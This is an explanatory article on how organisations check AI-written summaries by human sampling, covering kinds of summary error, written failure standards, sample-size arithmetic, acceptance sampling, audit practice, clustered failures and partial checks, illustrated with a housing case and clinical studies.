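# Checking AI-generated summaries by human sampling: how much to check and what it costs

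## What counts as an error in a summary, and what checking involves

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to write, and summarising is one of its most common uses in offices. Hospitals use language models to condense patient records and write up consultations. Public bodies use them to summarise referrals, interviews and case files. The UK Home Office, for example, has used one to summarise asylum interviews. A doctor or official then acts on the summary, often without reading the original document.

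AI models make mistakes when they summarise, but comparing every summary with its source can take more time than the summaries save. Organisations therefore have people check a sample against the source documents, and use the results to draw conclusions about the rest. The reliability of those conclusions depends first on what the checkers count as an error and how they look for it.

### A short case file

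Suppose that a housing officer types these notes during a telephone call. They are the source document, the text that the summary condenses.

> Call from Ms Rowe, 14 March. Has rented the flat since June 2021, lives there with her son (6). Landlord served notice on 2 March, wants them out by 2 May. Mild asthma, uses an inhaler. Damp in the bedroom. Owes £300 rent, paying it back at £50 a month. Former partner has turned up at the building twice since January. She does not feel safe there at night.

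A language model condenses the notes as follows.

> Ms Rowe has rented her flat since June 2021 and lives there with her son, aged 6. Her landlord wants her to leave by 2 May. She has severe asthma and the bedroom is damp. She owes £300 in rent and has applied for a hardship payment.

The summary contains eight claims. A claim is a single statement that a checker can compare with the source on its own. Six of the claims match the notes. "Severe asthma" is a distortion, because the asthma is in the notes but the model has changed its severity. A checker can find this in seconds by searching the notes for "asthma" and reading the word beside it. The hardship payment is an unsupported claim, which is one that the source neither contains nor implies. Checking it takes a little longer, because the checker has to search for "hardship", "payment" and "applied", find only the repayment plan, and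 make sure nothing else in the notes means the same thing. In both cases, the checker knows what to look for from the words in the summary.

The visits from the former partner are an omission, something important in the source that the summary leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that an omission leaves no text to point at. The checker therefore has to read the notes from the beginning and decide whether the summary includes each item and, if not, whether it should. The summary also leaves out the inhaler and the £50 a month, but most housing officers would not mind. Summaries are meant to leave things out, so a checker who reports an omission is also judging what is relevant.

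The extra reading needed to find omissions is trivial for eight lines of notes, but it is most of the work with real files. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes that a language model had written from mock primary-care consultations. The doctors had to read 12,999 sentences of notes to look for invented content (about 29 per consultation) and 49,590 sentences of transcript to look for omissions (about 110 per consultation). Written records are no quicker to read. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, by Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), family doctors took a median of seven minutes to read one simulated record of ten appointments, which they then had to condense to about 100 words.

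Comparing the model's summary with one that a person wrote from the same file only works if the person's version is right. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the same consultations, and judged that every note contained at least one material discrepancy, most often a missing fact.

### Claims, summaries and decisions

Two of the eight claims about Ms Rowe are wrong, so the error rate per claim is 25%. This figure excludes the omission, because an omission is not a claim. The error rate per summary is 100%, because the only summary checked contains errors.

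The difference between counting errors per claim and per summary matters most when errors are rare. If each claim is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, a summary of *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 claims and an error rate of 1% per claim, this probability is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so a supplier may report 99% accuracy for a tool whose users find an error in every fifth or sixth summary. With 50 claims, it is about 39%.

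Independence is a strong assumption, and it usually makes the estimated error rate per summary too high. For example, 1,000 summaries of 20 claims each might contain 200 wrong claims. If those errors fall five to a summary, because one garbled recording causes several at once, only 40 summaries (4%) contain any error. Converting a rate per claim into a rate per summary therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

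Published figures mix these units. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations (invented content) in 1.47% of note sentences. If hallucinations occurred independently at that rate in notes of 29 sentences, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The true share was probably lower, because some of the 18 versions of the set-up they tried did far worse than others. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of this kind, published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest rate matches the per-sentence figure, so some of the spread may come from the choice of denominator.

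The choice between scoring harm per error and per summary can also affect whether one writer looks safer than another. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports a comparison at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), in which 22 senior doctors rated summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. Individual errors were about equally harmful, averaging 1.34 for the physicians and 1.35 for the model on a scale from 0 to 7. But the model made more errors per summary (2.91 against 1.82), and its summaries had a higher overall harm score (0.84 against 0.36), though harm was low on both measures.

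The people affected care about a larger unit still, the decision in their case. A decision may rest on several summaries. If it rests on three, each with 20 claims and the same 1% error rate, there is a 45% chance of at least one error somewhere in the case. Most such errors would not change the decision. To identify those that would, someone has to decide the case again from the source documents. The medical studies discussed here only score how much harm an error could do.

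### What kinds of error occur

The best-documented early study, also from UCSF, is *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025). It used the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to summarize the doctor's notes from 100 random emergency visits. Two emergency-medicine residents compared each summary with its note and settled disagreements by discussion, consulting a senior doctor when necessary. To separate distortion from invention, they called an error an "inaccuracy" if the correct value was in the note and a "hallucination" if it was not.

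Only 33% of the GPT-4 summaries and 10% of the GPT-3.5 summaries were free of errors. GPT-4 summaries were much less likely to contain inaccuracies (10% against 36%) and less likely to contain hallucinations (42% against 64%), but omissions were almost as common (47% against 50%). GPT-4's hallucination rate is inflated because the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, and the largest group of its hallucinations, 15 of them, came from the model filling in the gaps. One of these was the most dangerous error in the study, in which the summary gave stroke as the likely cause of vertigo in a patient diagnosed with migraine. Both models are old, so these percentages can't be applied to current models.

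Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected reactions to a summarising tool inside the records system at UC San Diego Health. Ten physicians left free-text comments on 147 summaries. They mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information five times. One physician noted that a work-up for a kidney transplant was in the notes but not in the summary. Another noticed that a heart-valve narrowing was described as moderate in the summary, although a cardiologist had called it severe. Kahl and colleagues classed this as a hallucination, though it is clearly a distortion.

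Those are counts of comments, not error rates. Nobody compared all 147 summaries with their sources, and a physician who has not read the old notes cannot notice what the summary dropped, so 46 may well be too low. The tool was already dated when the physicians tried it in 2024. It ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and because of its small text limit it sometimes took in only a couple of notes, which drew 27 complaints.

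Two other hospital projects asked doctors to report errors by type. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at UC Davis Health assessed 356 of their own notes, which were drafted by an AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and writes the note. Stanford University (2026) reported the feedback on 100 summaries from its own ten-week pilot. According to TechTarget, 11 hospital doctors in the pilot received nightly drafts from a tool running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

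| Share of summaries with the error | Unsupported claim | Distortion | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 64% | 36% | 50% |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 | 42% | 10% | 47% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 11.5% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Stanford University | 2% | 20% | 25% |

The categories match only roughly. The table's distortions at UC Davis were real information from the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person. The rows also differ in who checked and how thoroughly, so they cannot show a trend over time. Still, omission is the most common error in every row except the oldest model's.

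Doctors also leave important information out of summaries. In the study by Shemtob and colleagues, doctors who did not know who had written each summary rated GPT-4's as less likely to omit important information than those of other doctors. But in the UCSF discharge comparison, the model's summaries scored lower for comprehensiveness. The first task was to summarize a patient's recent history in 100 words and the second was to give a full account of a hospital stay, and a busy doctor may leave more out of the short one.

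### Severity, and writing the standard first

Most studies grade errors by severity, because a count that treats a wrong job title like a wrong drug dose is of little use. Taylor and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5. An irrelevant remark about a patient's ability to use a computer scored 1, a false statement that a patient had diabetes scored 4, and the omission of a scan that the clinician had discussed scored 5. About 32% of the notes raised some concern, but only 5.3% contained an error that scored 4 or 5. Asgari and colleagues used two grades, calling an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. By that definition, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 major errors, compared with 84 for hallucinations. Manufacturing inspectors make a similar distinction. The standards body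 ASTM defines a major defect as one likely to cause failure or materially reduce the product's usability for its intended purpose.

"For its intended purpose" is the part that applies best to summaries. An organisation can write down what its summaries are for and which errors would defeat that purpose. A summary fails if it contains at least one such error, and the failure rate is the share of summaries that fail in a stated group, such as all the referrals summarised in March. The housing office might rule that a summary fails if an error could affect the household's priority, a deadline or anyone's safety. By that standard, Ms Rowe's summary fails on both the asthma and the former partner, while the missing repayment plan does not count against it. The hardship payment is arguable, because reporting an application that never happened might stop an officer from suggesting one. The office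 should settle such points in the text of the standard.

Without shared rules, careful reviewers judge errors in a summary differently. A physician in the Stanford pilot rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm because it recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics without explaining that the treatment course was complete and that the tablets were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. According to Stanford University, independent reviewers then found that the same summary posed no risk.

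The clearest example of how far the standard alone can move a result is the study behind the 2026 reports that about one in three AI-written clinical notes contains an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each important candidate, with instructions to reject it if rejection was at all defensible, and a third decided when they disagreed. In 177 notes (31.3%), at least one finding survived. The surviving findings included physical examinations recorded in notes of telephone calls, and a patient called John Smith described as "a 32-year-old woman".

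The team then reviewed the candidates from 115 of the notes again, using the stricter of the two models and the same evidence. They changed only the instruction, which now told the model to uphold any error, even a minor or arguable one, that a sensible colleague would ask to have fixed before the note was filed. The share of notes with a verified error rose from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians who checked small samples upheld 32 of 33 verified findings, so the strict count contains few false alarms. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors, which suggests that practising doctors would set a much lower threshold than the strict instruction did.

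The standard also affected the mix of errors. Omissions made up 23% of the findings that were upheld, against 54% to 86% of errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare, most of which relied on human reviewers. A reviewer told to refute findings can nearly always argue that a missing fact was not needed. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, ten were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, perhaps under a heading where no reader would look for it. A written standard has to specify whether a fact placed elsewhere in the note counts as an omission.

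A team therefore has to set the standard before anyone reads the first summary. A team that has already seen the errors can, without being dishonest, define "serious" so that the failure rate looks comfortable or alarming, and the next team's figure will not be comparable with it.

### Who checks, and for what purpose

In user review, the person who is about to use the summary checks it as part of their ordinary work. In a sample audit, someone whose task is to find errors checks selected summaries against their sources. People overlook errors in both roles, but the conditions are very different. The UC Davis physicians were doing something close to user review. They had been in the room, and they usually assessed a note within hours, from memory and without a transcript. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds. An official who reads a summary of somebody else's interview has no such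 memory, and unless she opens the transcript, she can catch only what looks odd in the summary itself.

User review also leaves poor records. An official who spots a wrong date usually corrects it without recording the error, so the organisation never learns about it. Counting edits is not a reliable way to measure errors either. At UC Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft but had no concerns about two thirds of the notes they assessed, so much of the editing was presumably a matter of taste. They left 15% of drafts unchanged, which could mean that the drafts were sound or that nobody had read them.

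The kind of checking an organisation needs depends on what the checking is for. If the aim is to correct each summary before someone acts on it, every summary has to be checked, because a sample audit of one in fifty leaves the other 49 uncorrected. User review is the natural way to do this, but users have to catch the errors every time.

Estimating the failure rate requires checkers to select summaries at random, judge them all by the same written standard, and count how many of them fail. Checkers who pick suspicious-looking files may correct more errors per hour, but the share of failures among those files is not the failure rate of the whole group.

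An organisation may also want to decide whether a batch of summaries, or the tool itself, is fit for use. Industry has long used acceptance sampling for such decisions. Inspectors draw a random sample from a batch and accept or reject the whole batch on the result. The US military first applied the method to bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have used them all up. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, says the main purpose is to decide whether the batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. For example, if any failing summary sends the batch back, a checker who finds one in the third file can reject the batch and stop there, even though three files give very little information about how many of the others fail.

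## How many summaries to check

The number of summaries to check depends on how rare failures are and on whether the checker wants to find a failure, estimate how common failures are, or decide whether to accept a whole batch. Suppose a housing officer checks ten summaries against the call notes. If one summary in ten has a serious error, she still has a 35% chance of picking ten sound ones, so ten sound summaries don't show that the tool is reliable. The basic calculations assume that the checker never makes a mistake and that every summary is equally likely to be sampled.

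### Finding at least one failure

Let *p* be the failure rate. In a large batch, each summary picked at random fails with probability almost exactly *p*, regardless of the earlier results. The chance of finding at least one failing summary in *n* checks is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for errors among the claims of one summary.

If a fraction *p* of the summaries are faulty, the chance that all *n* summaries in a random sample are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the sample to have at least a 95% chance of including a faulty summary, this must be no more than 0.05. The smallest sample that meets this condition is *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

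| Failure rate | Chance of finding a failure in 30 checks | In 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 2,995 |

A reviewer who checks 30 summaries will usually find at least one failure if the tool fails one time in ten, but will usually find none if it fails one time in a hundred. Each tenfold fall in the failure rate requires about ten times as many checks for the same chance of finding one.

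Most samples are therefore too small to detect very rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and also finds that 299 clean trials are needed for a failure rate of 1%. Kaur then calculates that 520 clean trials are about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But they are only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is very weak evidence. An office worried about a one-in-a-thousand error, such as a summary that attaches one person's history to another's name, would do better to check every summary for that single error than to audit a few hundred in full.

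### When the sample contains no failures

A checker who finds no failures in *n* summaries can still put an upper limit on the failure rate, *p*. The conventional choice is the upper 95% limit, which is the failure rate at which the chance of finding no failures would be 5%. At that rate, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996/*n*. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is close to 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 100 checks without a failure, the upper 95% limit is about 3%, and after 300 it is about 1%.

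In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which reported a death or lost limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of operations in the series. The approximation works even for small samples. With 20 clean checks, it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact limit of 14%.

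The limit is the upper end of a confidence interval, a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true error rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of missing the true rate on one side, because the checker only wants to know how high the rate could be. An ordinary two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper end from about 3/*n* to about 3.7/*n*.

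When a batch is very large, a sample with no errors can still leave room for many errors in the rest. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of tests for language models, screened more than a million research records. In a later review of rejected records, one sample of 200 from a pool of 980,323 contained none that belonged in the survey. If every record in that pool had the same chance of selection, the rule of three puts the upper limit on missed records at 1.5%, or about 14,700. The true number may well be tiny, but based on those 200 checks alone, the screening could have missed about as many relevant records as the 14,767 it kept. The survey reports the counts without projecting them to the whole pool, which seems right.

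Each failure found raises the upper limit on the failure rate. In 100 checks, the limit is about 3% with no failures, 4.7% with one and 6.2% with two.

### Estimating the failure rate

If an office only wants to know whether the failure rate is tolerable, an upper limit on the rate is enough. Comparing this year's rate with last year's, or the office's own tool with a competitor's, requires an estimate with a known margin of error.

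Score each failing summary as 1 and each sound one as 0. The average score in the sample is the estimated failure rate. The variance of a single score is *p*(1 − *p*), so the average of *n* independent scores has a standard error, or typical distance from the true rate, of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In about 95% of large random samples, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the chosen margin *d* and solving for *n* gives

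*n* = 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

For a failure rate near 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this is 3.8416 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385 checks. A margin of 2 points needs about 865, and a margin of 1 point about 3,460. Halving the margin quadruples the number of checks, because *d* is squared. At a failure rate of 10%, a sample of 29 summaries will almost certainly include at least one failure, but measuring the rate to within 3 points takes more than 13 times as many checks.

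The formula requires a guess at the rate the office wants to measure. The office can get one from a small pilot or, more cautiously, use 50%, at which *p*(1 − *p*) is largest. *ES-Trace* (2026), in which a language model graded documents about the data behind code-writing models, used 50%. People independently graded 230 items, a number the researchers justified by a worst-case margin of 5.93 points. Samples of a few hundred are typical of such work. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, by Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, notes that earlier research needed that many randomly drawn human judgments to estimate how well a language model agreed with people about which search results were relevant.

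The formula is unreliable when failures are rare. If one summary in a sample of 100 fails, it gives an estimate of 1% with a margin of about 2 points, so the interval extends below zero. If none fails, the margin is zero, which would mean that 100 checks had proved the tool never fails. Exact methods avoid both problems. For one failure in 100, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, which is asymmetric around the estimate and has a much higher upper limit than the formula's 3% or so.

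### Why the number matters more than the percentage

How much a checker learns depends on how many summaries she reads, not on the size of the batch, which appears in none of the formulas above. If 5% of summaries fail, the next one picked at random has a 5% chance of failing, whether the office has a thousand more or a million. Managers often set checking targets as percentages anyway, such as 5% of all summaries.

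Checking 5% of summaries gives very different assurance to different offices. A team with 200 summaries checks ten, which is too few to learn much. Even if all ten are sound, the team can only say that the failure rate is probably below about 25%. A team with 10,000 summaries checks 500, which may be more than it needs. If all 500 are sound, it can say that the failure rate is probably below 0.6%.

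Batch size does matter when the sample is a large part of the batch, because every summary checked is one fewer to be uncertain about. The finite-population correction takes account of this. If *n*₀ is the sample size from the ordinary formula and *N* is the number of summaries in the batch, the corrected size is

*n* = *n*₀ / (1 + (*n*₀ − 1)/*N*).

For a failure rate near 10% and a margin of 3 points, the correction has these effects:

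| Summaries in the batch | Checks needed | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 218 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 278 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 370 | 3.7% |
| 100,000 | 383 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 385 | 0.04% |

Going from 10,000 summaries to a million adds 15 checks. *Accelerating Discovery* (2025) reports a test of a language model that sorted 8,482 possible sources for a literature review. The researchers wanted a 5-point margin and assumed a rate of 50%, which also requires 385 checks before correcting for the number of sources. The correction reduced the sample to 368.

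Auditors of company accounts work on the same principle. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's version of the international standard on audit sampling, lists the number of items in the population as having a "negligible effect" on sample size. It also warns that sampling may be inefficient for small populations. For example, in a batch of 100 summaries with a 1% failure rate, a checker needs to read 95 to have a 95% chance of finding the one that fails, so she might as well read all 100.

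### Accepting or rejecting a batch

An office that uses acceptance sampling to decide whether to release a month's summaries needs a rule, fixed in advance, that usually accepts good batches and rejects bad ones. Telephone engineers developed such rules well before the wartime testing of bullets. *Sampling inspection tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1944) collects work first published in the Bell telephone system's technical journal. Each of its simplest plans specifies a sample size and the largest number of defects an inspector can find in the sample and still accept the batch.

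The office could check 100 summaries from a batch and accept the batch if at most two fail. The probability of acceptance is the sum of the probabilities of finding zero, one and two failures. If 1% of the summaries in a large batch would fail, those probabilities are 36.6%, 37.0% and 18.5%, so the office accepts the batch about 92% of the time. If 5% would fail, they are 0.6%, 3.1% and 8.1%, so the office accepts it about 12% of the time.

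The office risks accepting a bad batch, which Dodge and Romig call the consumer's risk, and rejecting a good one, which they call the producer's risk. If the office regards 5% as bad and 1% as good, the plan has a consumer's risk of 12% and a producer's risk of 8%. The person whose case rests on a summary bears much of the consumer's risk, while the office bears the producer's risk because it has to recheck work that was good enough.

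Other plans balance the risks differently.

| True failure rate | Accepts if at most 2 of 100 fail | Accepts if none of 59 fails | Accepts if at most 4 of 181 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 68% | 30% | 70% |
| 3% | 42% | 17% | 37% |
| 5% | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Accepting a batch only if a sample of 59 summaries contains no failures keeps the consumer's risk at 5%, but it also rejects 45% of batches in which only 1% of summaries fail. Keeping both the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting such a good batch at or below 5% takes about 181 checks. None of the plans distinguishes well between failure rates of 2% and 3%, so an office that cares about that difference needs a much larger sample.

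The plan that requires the least inspection depends on what happens after a rejection. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, assume that inspectors then examine the whole batch and correct or replace every defective item. In their worked example, a batch contains 1,000 pieces, the buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch with 3% defects, and the factory normally produces 0.45% defects. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed would protect the buyer but reject 28.7% of normal batches, so inspectors would examine an average of 340 pieces per batch. A sample of 170 with two defects allowed gives the same protection and rejects only 4.2% of normal batches, so the average falls to 205 pieces, the lowest of any plan Dodge and Romig compare.

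Checking every summary in a rejected batch also limits how many failures get through in the long run. If an office applies the 100-summary plan to batches of 1,000, checks rejected batches in full, and corrects every failure it finds, the average failure rate after checking cannot exceed about 1.2%, however bad the tool is. The worst case occurs when about 2.3% of summaries fail before checking, which is low enough for many batches to pass. A tool with a 10% failure rate leaves fewer failures after checking, because the office would reject and correct almost every batch. The 1.2% limit does not hold if the office releases rejected batches without checking and correcting them.

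Dodge and Romig also suggest that sampling may not be suitable at all for a characteristic that is vital to how the product works, if full inspection is feasible. By the same reasoning, an office might check every housing file for threats of violence and use sampling for lesser errors.

### How auditors use the same arithmetic

Auditors face a similar problem when they test whether a company's staff have followed a safeguard, such as getting approval before making a payment. They cannot examine every payment, so they check a sample and count the deviations, or cases where staff did not follow the safeguard. Before sampling, they decide what rate of deviation is tolerable. Under *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, a tolerable rate of 5% or less might be reasonable if the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more might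 be reasonable if other tests will provide some of the assurance.

The PCAOB gives an example with a tolerable rate of 5% and a sample of 60. If the auditor finds no deviations, she may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If she finds two or more, she may conclude that the risk is too high. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no deviations only 4.6% of the time, but two or fewer 42% of the time. Finding two therefore does little to rule out a true rate of 5%, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%. The example leaves out the case of exactly one deviation. At a true rate of 5%, a sample would contain one or none 19% of the time, well above the 5% to 10% risk that the standard suggests an auditor might accept.

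Under the UK Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), auditors are mainly concerned about overestimating how well a safeguard works, because that can lead to a wrong opinion on the accounts. Underestimating it usually leads to extra work, which should reveal the mistake. Similarly, a rejected batch of summaries is checked again, but nobody has a reason to recheck an accepted one.

An office that checks summaries could easily adopt three more rules from the audit standards. First, auditors must make sure that the population they sample from is complete. An office that samples only from finished case files will miss every summary that a user found so poor that she deleted it and wrote her own. Second, auditors must normally count an item as a deviation if they cannot test it, perhaps because the paperwork is missing. A checker who skips every summary whose recording is lost or unintelligible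 may be skipping the ones most likely to be wrong. Third, auditors may dismiss a deviation as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work to make sure that it does not reflect a wider problem. Teams will be tempted to explain away a failure when they have found three and their rule allows two.

### Failures that come in groups

The formulas treat each check as a separate piece of evidence, but errors in summaries are often correlated because the same weakness in a model or prompt produces the same mistake repeatedly. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), which applies ideas from acceptance sampling to AI-generated documents, makes similar assumptions and lists correlated errors among its model's limitations.

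In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which compared models on summarizing reports of stroke operations, about three quarters of all hallucinations either gave the wrong side for a blood vessel or named the wrong vessel as reopened. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that the factual accuracy of legal summaries by five models varied across the 24 official languages of the European Union, broadly in line with how much material exists in each language. According to research cited in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), summaries are also less faithful when the content is complex, especially in cross-language tasks. A new prompt or model version can also change the failure rate abruptly.

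If checkers draw their sample in groups, such as ten summaries from each of 30 interviewers, the summaries within a group partly repeat one another's information. Let *m* be the number of summaries checked in each group, and let *r* be the correlation between two summaries in the same group, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always pass or fail together. The variance of a group's total score is then *m* individual variances plus *m*(*m* − 1) shared terms, each *r* times as large. Compared with independent summaries, the variance is larger by a factor of

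1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

This factor is the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a paper about testing the cultural values of language models, attributes it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the number of independent checks that would be equally informative.

With 300 summaries in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 300 checks are equivalent to only about 107 independent ones. At a failure rate of 10%, the margin of error grows from 3.4 points to 5.7. A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. It would arise if one interviewer in ten had half their summaries fail, perhaps because of a bad microphone, and the others had about one in 18 fail.

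Measured correlations can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, put 120 prompts to four models five times each, for 2,400 answers. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Analysts can calculate the margin directly from grouped data by using clustered standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that the adjustment depends on how closely results within a group are related. If summaries within a group always pass or fail together, each group counts as a single observation, and if they are unrelated, the ordinary formula applies. The method needs many groups, however. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, below which the calculated margins tend to be too narrow,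 so even the adjusted margin for 30 interviewers probably understates the uncertainty.

The simplest remedy is to avoid drawing the sample in groups. Checking one summary from each of 300 interviewers makes *m* equal to 1, and the design effect disappears. More generally, a simple random sample of individual summaries gives a valid estimate for the batch even if its failures are heavily clustered. *GYROval* credits the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues with showing that the need for an adjustment depends on how researchers draw the sample, not only on the correlation. Checkers usually sample in groups because it is convenient. A checker who reads everything from Monday morning has chosen what auditors call a block, and IAASA warns that neighbouring items tend to resemble one another and differ from items elsewhere.

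A random sample describes only the batch it was drawn from. Dodge and Romig advise inspectors not to combine products made under different conditions, and a summarising tool's conditions change whenever its supplier updates the model or someone rewrites the prompt. A sample from March cannot establish the failure rate of a version installed in April. An office can compare the two versions by running both on the same source documents. In *Who Gets Named*, all four models answered the same prompts, which made comparisons between them more precise because a difficult prompt was difficult for all of them.

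### Small groups with high failure rates

An accurate overall rate can hide serious problems in a small group of cases. Suppose the housing office produces 10,000 summaries a year, 200 of them from calls made through an interpreter. If 40% of the summaries of interpreted calls and 1% of the others fail, the overall failure rate is 1.8%. Under the plan to check 100 summaries and allow two failures, the office would accept the year's work about 74% of the time. The sample would contain two interpreted calls on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none.

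The office is right that the overall rate is low, but callers who need an interpreter face a risk 40 times as high as everyone else's on every call. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, describe uneven performance across subgroups and types of input as a known weakness of AI systems. They therefore test whether every subgroup above a chosen size reaches a minimum level of performance, which is a stricter standard than a good average.

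A larger sample helps less when one verdict is rare, because most of the extra checks go to the common verdict. The 368 sources sampled in *Accelerating Discovery* included only 11 that the language model had marked as relevant. Even if people had agreed with all 11, up to about 24% of the model's "relevant" verdicts could still have been wrong. The 96% agreement rate mostly reflects sources that the model did not mark as relevant.

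To learn about a small group, the office has to sample that group separately. Checking 64 of the 200 interpreted calls at random would measure a failure rate near 40% to within about 10 points, but the result would apply only to interpreted calls. IAASA likewise says that auditors checking accounts may apply results from one part of a population only to that part. If failures share a feature, such as a location or a period of time, IAASA suggests that the auditor can identify every item with that feature and check them all. For the housing office, that would mean reading the remaining 136 interpreted calls.

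## What a partial check of one long summary shows

A sample of summaries can show how often a tool fails, but an official usually has to decide whether to trust the one summary in front of her, which may contain dozens of claims. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split 400 hospital summaries by two language models into single facts and counted about 52 per summary for one model and 60 for the other. A reviewer short of time might check five facts in a summary, find all five correct and trust the rest. Bańka and Chudziak work out how much trust those five checks justify.

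### The chance that a bad summary passes

Suppose that a summary contains *n* claims and that *f* of them are wrong, meaning unsupported or distorted. The reviewer picks *b* claims at random, compares them with the source, and passes the summary if all of them are correct. There are C(*n*, *b*) equally likely ways to pick *b* claims from *n*, and C(*n* − *f*, *b*) of those ways avoid every wrong claim. A bad summary therefore passes with probability

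*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*).

If a summary has 40 claims, two of them wrong, and the reviewer checks five, the summary passes only if both wrong claims are among the 35 left unchecked. The chance is 35/40 for the first wrong claim and then 34/39 for the second, so *q* is 35/40 × 34/39, or about 76%. If only one claim is wrong, *q* is the unchecked share, 35/40, or about 88%.

In a real example from *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), the researchers' fact-checking software split a machine-written summary of a hospital stay into 30 claims and found support in the patient's records for 27. It found no mention in the records of two things the summary claimed, vomiting and a history of heart muscle disease. The summary also said that doctors had intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock, but they had done so for a procedure. A reviewer who checked five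 of the 30 claims at random would miss all three errors 57% of the time.

### How much a pass is worth

Let *p* now stand for the probability, before any checking, that the summary is sound. (In the earlier formulas *p* was the failure rate, so this is the reverse.) If the reviewer makes no mistakes, a sound summary always passes and a bad one passes with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a summary is sound, given that it passed, is

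*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Bańka and Chudziak use the term "Predictive Value of Pass" for the probability that a summary is sound given that it passed the check. If the reviewer initially thinks the summary is equally likely to be sound or bad, five clean checks out of a possible 40 raise that probability from 50% to only about 57%.

A pass multiplies the odds that the summary is sound by 1/*q*, which is 1.31 here, whatever the starting odds. If an office knows that 90% of its summaries are sound, a pass raises the probability that this one is sound from 90% to 92%. The official can be fairly confident in such a summary, but her five checks add very little to the confidence she already had from the tool's record.

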